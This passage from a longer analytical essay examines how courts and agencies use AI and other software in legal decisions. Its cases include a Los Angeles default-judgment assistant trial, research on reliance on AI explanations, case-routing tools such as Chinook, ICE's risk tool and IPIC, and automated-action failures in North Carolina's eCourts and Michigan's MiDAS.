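Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Those checks involve searching many pages for one fact, which takes a person a long time, but the fact is quick to confirm once somebody has found the page. Tracing a debt through several sales takes more reasoning, and the assistant saved less time there.

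Calculations from the published figures also show which mistakes the assistant prevented. Each group had 89 unmet requirements to find across its 204 analysed reviews. Students working alone missed 22, and students with the assistant missed 14. Six of the eight extra catches came from comparing the amounts in the request and the complaint. Of the 11 defects serious enough to rule out judgment altogether, students caught 8 without the assistant and 9 with it.

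Most of the overall gain therefore came from students no longer objecting to requests that were in order. When students working alone rejected a file over the date of the last payment, they were wrong more than half the time. Fewer false objections mainly benefit the debt buyers. But the Los Angeles court approves nearly everything, so it has the opposite problem.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject may have hidden a larger benefit that would appear in court. That's possible, but an attorney who is used to approving requests might treat "Satisfied" as a reason to move on. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should help settle this.

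### Following a wrong recommendation

Students in Worledge and colleagues' study corrected most of the assistant's mistakes. But in some cases, spread across the requirements, they followed a wrong recommendation when students without the assistant got the answer right. The losses from following bad advice were smaller than the gains from following good advice.

Students also made errors by rejecting correct recommendations. Based on the accuracy figures, the assistant made roughly 104 wrong recommendations in the 204 reviews. If students corrected more than half of these, they missed fewer than 52. But students with the assistant made about 90 errors in total, so at least 38 or so must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. As with the bail judges who overrode an algorithm, a reviewer's disagreement doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

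The last column of the table shows that students working alone made about 0.8 errors per file, students with the assistant about 0.44, and the assistant alone about 0.5, though the difference between the last two figures is too small to be sure of. So a student who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would have been more accurate than the average student working alone, and nearly as accurate as one who used the assistant carefully. A court that measured only accuracy would have little reason to stop its staff from doing this. Any objection would have to rest on the law, which makes a person responsible for considering the evidence, or on the cases in which a careful reader would have seen what the assistant missed.

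### Quotations and explanations

The assistant cites passages because earlier research suggested that explanations alone can make things worse. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people only to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. A fluent account of the reasoning may not let them check. For example, "The last payment was in June 2020, so the claim is in time" sounds just as convincing if the date is wrong, but a reader can check the date against a highlighted line in a bank statement.

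An experiment with 308 American adults, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gives this some support. Participants were asked difficult factual questions and shown a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong. They agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time when the chatbot gave no explanation or links to sources. Agreement rose to 83% with an explanation alone and fell to 68% with links alone. With both, it was 77%.

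The Default Assistant provides both, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. But the comparison isn't exact, because only about a quarter of people in the experiment clicked on a link, which led to a whole web page, whereas the assistant prints the passage itself under the explanation. The researchers had also chosen questions that most people get wrong, so some participants may have already believed the wrong answer.

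More detailed citations don't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written text with two interfaces. One gave ordinary source citations, and the other split the text into separate claims, matched each one to evidence, and marked unsupported claims. The researchers trusted the AI less after using the more detailed interface, but they kept about as much of its writing. Checking was hard work and their time was limited, as it is for court staff.

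The Los Angeles trial didn't measure how much the quotations contributed, because no group received recommendations without them. The nearest legal comparison is *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

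As with Learned Hand's links, an accurate quotation can still leave something out. Suppose a debt buyer sues in March 2024 and swears that the borrower last paid in June 2020, within the four-year limit. A statement on page 40 shows that the last payment was in November 2019, outside the limit. If the assistant retrieves only the sworn declaration, it will quote the declaration correctly and recommend "Satisfied". A reviewer who clicked the citation would only confirm the quotation, because the evidence against it is on a page the assistant didn't cite.

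### How much checking 30,000 requests allow

At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time attorney works, assuming a working year of about 1,800 hours. At the ten minutes the students were allowed, the same requests would take 5,000 hours and require one or two more attorneys.

If the assistant also cut review time by 26% in court, four minutes per file would become about three, and the annual total would fall to roughly 1,500 hours. But the students averaged nearly six minutes per file without the assistant and a little over four with it, so even with help they took slightly longer than the court's attorneys take now. Attorneys are more experienced, but they may also have less time left to save, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in speed could disappear if both groups worked under a tight time limit. A court that wanted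 more careful review could instead start from ten minutes per file. With the 26% cut, that would take about 3,700 hours a year.

The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on how many the reviewers catch. The next table assumes that all 30,000 files resemble those in the trial, that the assistant makes one wrong recommendation for every two files, and that reviewers add no errors.

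| Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | Number that get through each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15,000 |
| 50% | 7,500 |
| 80% | 3,000 |
| 95% | 750 |

For comparison, reviewers who erred as often as the students working alone would make about 24,000 errors a year. The assistant could therefore reduce the total number of errors even if reviewers caught few of its mistakes.

The total combines two kinds of mistake that harm different parties. If the assistant wrongly flags a requirement, a debt buyer may have to refile. If it fails to flag a real defect, somebody may lose wages over a debt that the debt buyer couldn't prove. Reviewers will probably catch fewer of the second kind, because they are more likely to recheck a flagged requirement than one marked "Satisfied".

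Suppose 12,000 of the 15,000 wrong recommendations are false flags and 3,000 are missed defects, and that reviewers catch 90% of the false flags and 50% of the missed defects. They would catch 82% of the errors overall but still let 1,500 defects through. A court would have to measure the two rates separately, perhaps by planting known errors among the recommendations.

A newer model than GPT-4.1 would probably make fewer mistakes, which would reduce every number in the table. It might also lower the catch rate, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to open the next file.

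### Other studies of people checking legal AI

Officials at Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, and a sample of their decisions was of similar quality. The pilot is valuable because these officials were working on real claims.

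Specialists had read every summary in the pilot before the officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot doesn't show whether the officials would have caught those errors themselves. They would have struggled to do so quickly, because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The officials interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not very good at judging what influences them.

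Other trials measured the quality of finished work instead of the share of errors caught. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2026) gave law students six legal tasks to do with a research tool that drew on real legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. According to AI World's (2026) summary, students who used the source-based tool submitted about as many invented facts and citations as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced some new ones. It is unclear from this result whether students checked the source-based tool's output carefully or the tool made few errors to begin with. o1-preview is also long out of date.

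In a newer trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students drafted a legal memo and then revised it with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, but some stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. In those cases, the students accepted a worse analysis than their own. This is more worrying for courts than a missed date, because the students had no quotation to check and would have had to trust their own reasoning over the AI's.

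Training people to check AI output may not be enough. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, the law lecturer Armin Alimardani describes a class in Australia that practised verifying AI output before writing an assignment. Of the 28 students who let Alimardani study their work, several still submitted false claims. They rarely cited fake sources, and more often cited real sources that did not support their claims. One student wrote that self-driving cars could remove nine out of ten cars from urban areas, but the source's figure was for shared driverless taxis combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

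Alimardani missed several of these mistakes while marking and found them only after spending hours on each assignment. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made the students less accurate, but it does illustrate how long a thorough check can take when a citation points to a whole document.

### Contested cases and questions of judgment

Reviewing a default suits this kind of tool about as well as any court task could. Most of the questions ask whether a document contains a fact, and three auditors with enough time can usually agree on the answer. Fok and Weld point out that most tasks can't be checked this easily, whatever explanation the software gives. In the supermarket case, a judge can use a highlighted passage to confirm that the cleaner said the floor was dry, but no passage can prove that the judge should believe the cleaner over the customer.

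A contested case, unlike a default, has an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. The Los Angeles trial can't show whether this makes up for the harder questions. It also can't show how often a judge would depart from a proposed result, because researchers can count errors only where there is an agreed right answer. How law students review a dozen files in an evening is also poor evidence of how an attorney will review files after a year of doing so.

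Even default review involves judgment, because somebody has to decide what each requirement means. Worledge and colleagues mention that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence. Competent judges could disagree, for example, about whether a debt buyer's employee may swear to records that the original bank created. If the court and the developers settle on "yes" and write it into the assistant, reviewers will see "Satisfied" in thousands of files, each with an accurate quotation from the employee's declaration. A reviewer could check every citation without learning that anyone had made a choice. Changing the answer later would take both a legal decision and new software, and the researchers concede that they have not solved this problem.

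## When software sorts cases and sets the default

The Los Angeles attorneys who review default judgments have to open every file, whatever the assistant recommends. Routing software is used earlier, when a court or agency sorts incoming cases into queues. This sorting can determine the outcome before anyone opens the file, even though the EU AI Act may exempt some of it as a "preparatory task".

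### From a filing to a queue

Suppose a prisoner asks a state's highest court for permission to appeal. Such courts mostly choose which cases to hear, and they refuse the great majority of requests. The prisoner's application runs to forty handwritten pages. Software scans it and extracts features, which are facts it can sort by, such as the type of case, the length of the sentence, the legal issues raised and whether a lawyer signed the papers. It then labels the application "routine" or "needs full review", using rules that staff wrote or patterns in applications the court has granted.

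The label puts the application in a queue, and the court treats each queue differently. An experienced staff attorney spends half an hour on an application marked for full review and writes a memo to the judges. A junior colleague spends three minutes on a routine one, with a draft refusal already in the file. Every Monday the judges receive a list of the routine applications, and if no judge asks to discuss any of them by Friday, the court refuses them all. The U.S. Supreme Court has long used a similar default without AI. The justices discuss only the petitions that at least one of them has put on a "discuss list", and refuse the rest.

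Suppose the prisoner's best argument, that a juror knew the victim, is on page 31, and the software missed it. The judges still have the power to grant the application, and the refusal goes out in their names. But the court never gave the application to anyone who had time to find the argument.

The Michigan Supreme Court already uses AI on applications for permission to appeal. Staff lawyers called commissioners study the applications and report to the justices, who decide. The software's influence depends on the stage at which it is used. A commissioner who reads an AI summary alongside the application can check one against the other. If software ranked the applications and commissioners read only the top ones closely, it would matter much more to applicants ranked near the bottom. An unsuccessful applicant would have trouble telling how the software had been used, because the justices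 usually refuse in a single sentence, stating that they are not persuaded the court should review the questions. An appeals court can look for a sentencing judge's independent reasons, but a refusal like this gives almost none, and there is no higher state court to look for them.

The way software routes cases can determine the outcome of some of them, even when a person signs every decision. Some cases never reach a person. Others arrive with a label that affects how the person reads them, and in some systems agreeing with the software takes less work than disagreeing.

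### The red-light images police never reviewed

A camera recorded Luis Torres Jimenez turning right on red at an intersection in Aventura, Florida, where a sign forbade it. He didn't deny the turn, but he objected that a private company sorted the city's camera images before the police saw them. Each month the company put about 5,000 images in a "working" database for officers to review and about 3,000 in a "non-working" one that officers did not use for tickets, so the company ended about three in every eight cases.

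Its staff checked that the camera had not misfired and that the licence plate was legible, then applied written rules the city had approved. One rule defined the edge of the intersection as the painted stop line, not the crosswalk or the kerb line. If the front tyres had crossed that line before the light turned red, staff did not send the image to the police. They had to send it if they were in doubt or the rules didn't cover the situation. An officer who decided to issue a ticket clicked "accept", which added the officer's electronic signature and badge number.

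The Florida Supreme Court upheld the system in *Jimenez v. State* (2018). State law allowed a city's agent, here the vendor, to "review" camera images before an officer issued a ticket. Jimenez argued that this covered only checking that the images were complete and usable. The court thought the word included some evaluation, and held that the vendor could sort images under written guidelines as long as an officer decided whether there was probable cause, meaning enough evidence to justify a ticket. Three justices who wrote separately came to a similar conclusion, according to WUSF (2018), a Florida public radio station. Jimenez had already dropped his broader argument that the city had handed over police power, so the ruling interprets one statute and doesn't set a general limit on delegation.

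Officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images they received, which helped the city because it showed they weren't signing everything. That rate doesn't cover the 3,000 images the company filtered out before they reached officers. The better safeguard for those was that the company recorded its reason for filtering out each image, and a police sergeant looked through the reasons from time to time.

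Jimenez also complained that other drivers might have done the same thing and escaped a ticket because of the sorting rules. The court compared them to speeders whom no officer happens to stop. The comparison works in Aventura because a driver benefits when an image is wrongly filtered out. It fails for the prisoner whose application is put in the routine queue by mistake, because that prisoner loses a real chance of an appeal. *Jimenez* is decent authority for letting a vendor screen out weak charges, but a court should hesitate to extend it to software that screens out people asking for something.

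### What the visa officer saw

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a Canadian work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022. Haghshenas argued that the decision came from AI in the form of Chinook, software the immigration department uses to process applications. He also argued that the decision could not be reasonable until someone explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

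In *Majid Haghshenas and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court of Canada ruled against Haghshenas. Justice Henry Brown accepted that the decision Haghshenas challenged "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", but found that an officer had made it. Regardless of whether AI was used, the court had to decide if the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable on the record. Brown wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance."

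The result is easy to defend on these facts because the officer gave reasons specific to Haghshenas's business plan, and a judge can compare those reasons with the plan. The officer noted that the plan forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 with no evidence of any clients, and that it budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to hold the equipment.

The general rule is harder to accept because Brown also relied on a presumption that the officer had considered all the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes rejected a similar presumption in the first *Morgan* case. If software left an important letter off the officer's screen, a court would still presume the officer had considered it unless the applicant could prove otherwise.

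Applicants have found that very difficult. In one case, described in a survey by the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, so they were missing from the court record. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left the issue open. In a later case, described on the legal news site Mondaq, the court rejected an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation because she had no "clear evidence" that it had replaced the officer or caused an unfair decision. The judge cited *Haghshenas* and three other 2023 rulings. In *Mehrara* (2024), applicants whose study permit and visa applications had failed also raised the use of Chinook. According to the Administrative Law Matters blog post *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about how the software is used.

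The department maintains that Chinook doesn't use AI to make decisions and that it recommends nothing. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the software presents information from the main case system in a more convenient form. If that is right, these rulings are poor guidance on software that ranks applicants or recommends results. Layout can still matter. An officer who sees an applicant's salary estimate in a spreadsheet column but has to open an attachment to find the letters from clients will probably notice the salary first.

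Britain's visa "streaming" algorithm rated applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, according to EIN, an immigration law website. The Home Office agreed to withdraw it in 2020 under threat of litigation. An official who opens a red file expects a problem before reading it. A large unexplained deposit in a bank statement may look like a gift from a parent in a green file and like money borrowed to inflate the balance in a red one. If the official refuses the visa, the refusal letter will probably mention the deposit but not the colour. A court applying the advisory standard would then find a reason that looks independent of the tool, even though the rating may have made the official suspicious of the deposit.

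### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) often decides whether someone it has arrested will wait for deportation proceedings in detention or at home. As Koulish and Evans (2022) explain in *Punishing with Impunity*, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a risk tool for these decisions in 2012, hoping to reduce detention by basing it on danger and the risk of flight. At first the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The tool lost the bond option in about 2015 and the release option in June 2017.

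According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department told reporters that it had removed "release" from the tool's recommendations to match an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". Officers could still release people, but the software could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) estimated the effect of the change on 5 June 2017 by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers rejected its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule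 officers who did.

Even before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone, but almost never a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting where this happens. He suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain it, since a judge can ignore a bail algorithm without asking anyone, while an ICE officer answers to managers in the agency that chose the software's options. The software was only one cause of the fall in releases, because officers had started departing from its release recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE removed the release option. But the sudden drop in June is hard to explain without that removal.

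In 2020 two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui Navarro, sued over what they called an unannounced policy at ICE's New York office of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied having such a policy, and its lawyers argued that a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, which left decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". ICE was using the advisory standard as a defence, and that defence might have succeeded if the court had examined only signed custody forms.

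In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York relied instead on totals that Hausman, then a doctoral student, had prepared for the plaintiffs. Among people whom the tool rated as a low risk of both flight and danger, the New York office detained 465 of 874 (53%) without bond before June 2017 and 310 of 322 (96%) afterwards. The government replied that most of the people it arrested had convictions or pending charges, but it didn't argue that this had suddenly changed in 2017. Hellerstein found that the policy probably existed and ordered the office to stop using stricter practices than it had used before June 2017.

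Velesaca's own file would have been poor evidence of any of this. He had two convictions for drunk driving, and an immigration judge later refused him bond because of them. A court that asked only whether anything besides the tool supported his detention would have immediately found those convictions.

An immigration judge could reconsider ICE's decision, but the plaintiffs alleged that people waited weeks or months for a proper hearing, and that about 40% of those who got one then received bond. If so, the default kept many people in detention for weeks or months until a judge reviewed their case and granted bond.

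Across all cases in New York, releases and bonds together fell from about 30% to about 2%. This is much more than the halving that Hausman attributes to the change in the software, so local managers or officers must have been doing something else as well.

In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case, train its officers, and have them document each assessment. The plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in March 2025. They reported that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). Newsday reported that Hellerstein ruled ICE was violating the settlement. *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that sued, adds that the order requires a plan for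 compliance and extends court monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply. Requiring officers to document each assessment evidently did not make them consider release. The plaintiffs' lawyers were able to detect the violation because the settlement also gave them regular figures.

### Accepting without a reason, rejecting with one

The Home Office now has a broader sorting tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Its rules filter people's records by set conditions and recommend which immigration action an official should consider next. The tool lists results in order of priority, and managers can narrow them. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

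The Home Office defended this design when someone requested details under freedom of information law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, records that defence in its ruling, *Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office said that staff may reject any recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because the official must still enter it in the main casework system. The ICO agreed that IPIC isn't an automated decision-making tool, and let the Home Office keep parts of the user guides secret because people might use them to avoid enforcement.

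The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials and took a less favourable view. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The extra time is useful for correcting a hasty rejection, but acceptances seem to need the longer period if a mistaken one could lead to someone's deportation.

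Suppose an official gets 60 recommendations in a day. Accepting one takes ten seconds, but rejecting one takes two minutes because the official must type an explanation. Rejecting a quarter of them would take half an hour, while accepting those 15 would take two and a half minutes. An official who is behind on the day's work may well accept the doubtful ones.

Asking officials why they reject a recommendation is sensible, because their explanations help the people who maintain the rules find the faulty ones. But the Home Office learns nothing comparable about acceptances. Each year it checks a random sample of data for its features and rules, which could expose a faulty rule but not an official who accepts recommendations without reading the record.

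The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office states that staff don't use it to decide visa applications, removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, deportations and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain. Both accounts may be accurate if the tool picks out whose bail conditions to review next and an official then decides what they should be. But a case's position in the list matters a great deal to someone facing deportation. The European court in SCHUFA would probably have wanted to know how often an accepted recommendation leads to enforcement.

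In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, criticised IPIC and other Home Office tools in a report on digital immigration enforcement. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the department answered that AI doesn't replace human decisions.

Sorting also depends on the underlying records, which the official handling a case may be unable to correct. In October 2024 the Home Office launched a border watchlist system called Helios. Incorrect records sent travellers to extra checks, and border staff who noticed a mistake had to get the owner of the original data to correct it, with no dedicated way of reporting the problem. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to a team that no longer had the power to make the corrections. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) reports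 that a temporary reporting system arrived a year later, and that by March 2026 it had led to the removal of about 5,000 incorrect records. In the meantime, an officer might have realised that a traveller was harmless and let them through, but the same record might have stopped them again on their next trip.

### Finding 255 misrouted filings

Routing can do a lot of harm in total even when the harm is invisible in any one case. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings a year. Software sends 85% of them, or 8,500, to a fast queue where staff spend three minutes on each. The other 1,500 get half an hour. If 3% of the fast-queue filings needed a full reading, 255 people a year have their cases read too quickly.

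Staff will catch some of the misrouted filings. If three minutes is enough for them to notice one in five, they will move 51 to the other queue and leave 204 where they are. If a full reading would have changed the result in a third of the remaining filings, then 68 people a year lose cases they should have won.

The court may still reasonably prefer the two queues. They take 1,175 hours of staff time a year, and if the court divided that time equally, every filing would get about seven minutes. That would help the 255 a little, but it would take 23 minutes away from each of the 1,500 filings the software correctly sorted as difficult. Somebody should know, however, that the queues lead to about 68 wrong results.

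The advisory standard is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the order in one of the 68 appeals has a person's signature and gives a reason that looks adequate, such as a failure to raise the issue earlier. It would probably pass the test in *Loomis*, because the label "routine" recommended no result and a member of staff supplied the reason. It also looks just like the orders in the 8,245 files where three minutes was enough. The losing party probably doesn't know the queue exists, so nobody objected to it. The Iowa cases show that failing to object can be enough to lose the argument on appeal.

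The standard works slightly better for a label that suggests a result, such as a red visa rating, if the official must record having seen it. If software filters a case out completely, there may be no signed decision to examine.

Outcome figures revealed the problem in *Velesaca* because the change was so large. They would not reveal 68 errors among 8,500 filings. If the court refused 95% of the filings in the fast queue, correcting all 68 errors would lower the refusal rate to 94.2%, a change too small for anyone to notice.

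A random check would do better. If experienced staff spent half an hour on each of 500 filings from the fast queue, the check would take 250 hours, and they would expect to find about 15 that belonged in the other queue. Chance could easily make that 9 or 21, so the estimate for the whole year would range from roughly 150 to 360. That estimate is precise enough to show that the problem isn't trivial, but the check directly helps only the people whose filings were sampled.

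The court could also copy Aventura's rule and send every doubtful case to a person with time to read it. Moving the 500 filings the software is least certain about from the fast queue to the full one would take another 225 hours a year. If the software tends to be less certain when it is wrong, those 500 would include far more than their share of the 255. Only the random check would find mistakes the software makes without signaling uncertainty, such as missing a juror problem on page 31.

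## When software acts on a case without waiting for a person

In most of the routing examples, a person still signed something at the end, even if they had read very little. Software that can write to a case-management system doesn't need that signature to accept or reject a filing, record that a defendant missed court, send a notice, close a file, or start a payment, an arrest or a release.

Other people and systems act on what the court's record contains. In North Carolina, staff enter "called and failed" when the court calls a case and the defendant doesn't answer. That entry can lead to an order for arrest and the loss of the defendant's bond. With paper files, a clerk carried the folder from one step to the next and had a chance to notice a mistake. Linked software can pass the entry on within seconds, and the next person to see it may be a police officer making a traffic stop.

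*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. A judge who orders a release makes a decision, and the jailer who opens the cell executes it. If software predicts that a claimant probably lied and goes straight to taking money from her wages, it can be hard to find the decision.

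### One warrant, two systems

North Carolina began moving its courts from paper to eCourts in February 2023, under a $100 million contract with Tyler Technologies. One part of eCourts, Odyssey, holds the court files, and another, eWarrants, holds the warrants and release orders that police and jails consult. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2024) in a federal lawsuit over eCourts describes how Timia Chaplin's case moved through both. It contains the plaintiffs' allegations, which no court has tested at trial.

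Chaplin missed a court date in December 2022, and the court issued a warrant. Police arrested her under the warrant on 4 March 2023, and she posted bond. On 16 March she came to court, where the charges and the warrant were dropped, and Odyssey listed the case as "resolved". Odyssey should then have sent the update to eWarrants but didn't. On 9 April an officer found the warrant still active and arrested her again. Eight days later, during a traffic stop, Chaplin asked another officer to check, and the warrant was still there.

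Chaplin was arrested over a charge that the court had dismissed. Nobody had decided that she should go to jail, and the officer who arrested her had no reason to doubt the warrant on the screen.

People did check in some of the other cases, but they checked the same record, so they could catch a misreading of it but not an error in it. Rotesha McNeil told a deputy that a court had cancelled her warrant months earlier. The deputy phoned the sheriff's office that held it, where an employee confirmed that it was valid, and McNeil spent about five hours in custody. Dennis Lassiter was in court on 7 July 2023, but Odyssey showed him as "called and failed". After his arrest in October, a magistrate refused to release him because Odyssey also showed a warrant from 2001, which he said had been settled more than twenty years earlier. The magistrate ticked a box on a form to confirm the warrant "via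 Electronic Warrants and/or Odyssey". Lassiter spent more than 36 hours in jail.

Qiana Robertson's court date moved from 26 June to 5 May without notice to her or her lawyer, so she missed it and police arrested her. The reason recorded in Odyssey was "Reset by Court", and according to the complaint, neither the clerk's office nor the prosecutors could say who had changed the date.

According to the complaint, state officials logged more than 573 software defects in the first ten weeks, and internal emails from June 2023 show that release orders for 179 warrants had disappeared by mistake, which left people who had already dealt with those warrants open to arrest. The complaint also reports that when Mecklenburg County joined in October, about 66 people within a four-day period stayed in jail well after they had met the conditions for release. Some waited two or three days for a release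 that used to take two to four hours.

### Who answers for eCourts

The defendants denied the allegations and largely blamed human error, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news site. Human error could explain Lassiter's case, since a person may have typed "called and failed" and better software wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. Chaplin's case is harder to explain that way because the court had recorded the correct result.

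The lawsuit shows how linked systems can make it harder to hold any one party responsible. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against the court clerks and administrators after the state's supreme court extended immunity to clerks. Lawyers for the state argued that holding someone on a warrant that looks valid doesn't in itself violate due process, as Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* reports. In that 2025 ruling, Judge William Osteen dismissed the claims against the Wake County sheriff, who had statutory immunity for carrying out warrants. He let the claims against Tyler and the Mecklenburg sheriff continue, but stressed that his view of Tyler's duty to the plaintiffs was preliminary.

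Tyler has settled without admitting wrongdoing. *Tyler Tech. To Pay $1.5M To Settle NC ECourts Class Action* (Perez, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court on 26 October 2026 to approve the $1.5 million agreement. Hundreds of people could receive payments, according to *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026). In June the claims against the Mecklenburg sheriff were still pending. Because of the settlement, no court is likely to decide whether Tyler's software caused these detentions.

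### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In North Carolina, software failed to carry out decisions that courts had made. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to make decisions as well as carry them out. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used its $47 million system, MiDAS, to find people guilty of benefit fraud through what the State of Michigan (2023) calls an "auto-adjudication process".

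MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with other records, such as employers' reports of wages. If the two differed, it sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. Someone who had found a job and stopped collecting benefits had little reason to look there. In the related case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court recounted the plaintiffs' allegation that the software entered a finding of fraud if the person didn't answer within ten days. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

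Michigan acknowledged a 93% error rate among fraud findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By then, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking. It later also reversed about 44% of the findings in which its staff had played some part.

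Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two records can't show intent. The employer may have made a mistake, or the claimant may have misunderstood the form. Court clerks may enter default judgments for fixed debts because only arithmetic remains, but MiDAS was deciding whether somebody had lied, which arithmetic can't settle.

The main lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and ended with a $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, which works out to roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said members would receive more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for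 jobless claimants*. The agency had first estimated that automated findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Many of the others had their findings reversed through the state's own reviews or an earlier settlement, though some waited years to get back money that the agency had used the software to take in weeks. The agency planned to spend $78 million on replacing MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

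Neither system was AI in the current sense. MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written, and eCourts is a records system whose parts failed to exchange updates. But the question of authority doesn't depend on whether the software is AI. Michigan law gave an agency the power to find fraud, and the question is whether anyone with that power considered if each claimant had lied.

AI changes which mistakes are likely. Unlike MiDAS, a modern language model could use a claimant's explanation to detect that the employer had reported a bonus twice. But MiDAS could take only the steps its designers had programmed, so officials could in principle have read the rules and seen what would happen to someone who didn't reply. An AI agent selects some of its steps as it runs, so nobody can review all of them in advance.

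### What staff can undo

A court that wants to let software act needs to know what happens when the software is wrong. Most entries can be corrected in the record, but the correction doesn't always repair the harm.

| What the software does | How staff can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a filing | Strike it and tell both sides | The other side's cost of answering it |
| Rejects a filing | Accept it late, if the law allows | A lost claim, if the deadline passed that night |
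| Sends a notice | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did after the first one |
| Closes a file | Reopen it | Deadlines missed in the meantime |
| Takes money | Refund it with interest | An eviction or a bankruptcy |
| Pays money out | Ask for it back | The loss, if the recipient has spent it |
| Triggers an arrest | Release the person and clear the warrant | The hours in custody, and perhaps a lost job |
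| Triggers a release | Issue a new warrant | Any harm the person did while free |

Wrongly rejecting a court filing can end a case, which is far worse than the afternoon somebody loses when a filing is wrongly accepted. Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already forbids clerks to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. A court could apply the same idea to software by letting it accept filings but requiring it to send every doubtful one to a clerk.

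How easily a mistake can be reversed also depends on how soon somebody notices it. If an agent closes 400 files a night and 2% of them should have stayed open, a clerk who checks every morning will find eight files to reopen, while one who checks once a month will find about 240. By then, some of the people in those cases will have missed a hearing.

The correction also has to reach every system that copied the mistake. On 4 March 2023, an officer stopped Kevin Spruill over a warrant that police had already served. Spruill showed his release papers, and the officer asked the sheriff's office to update the record. Four days later, according to the complaint, a deputy arrested Spruill on the same warrant when Spruill came to court.

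### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

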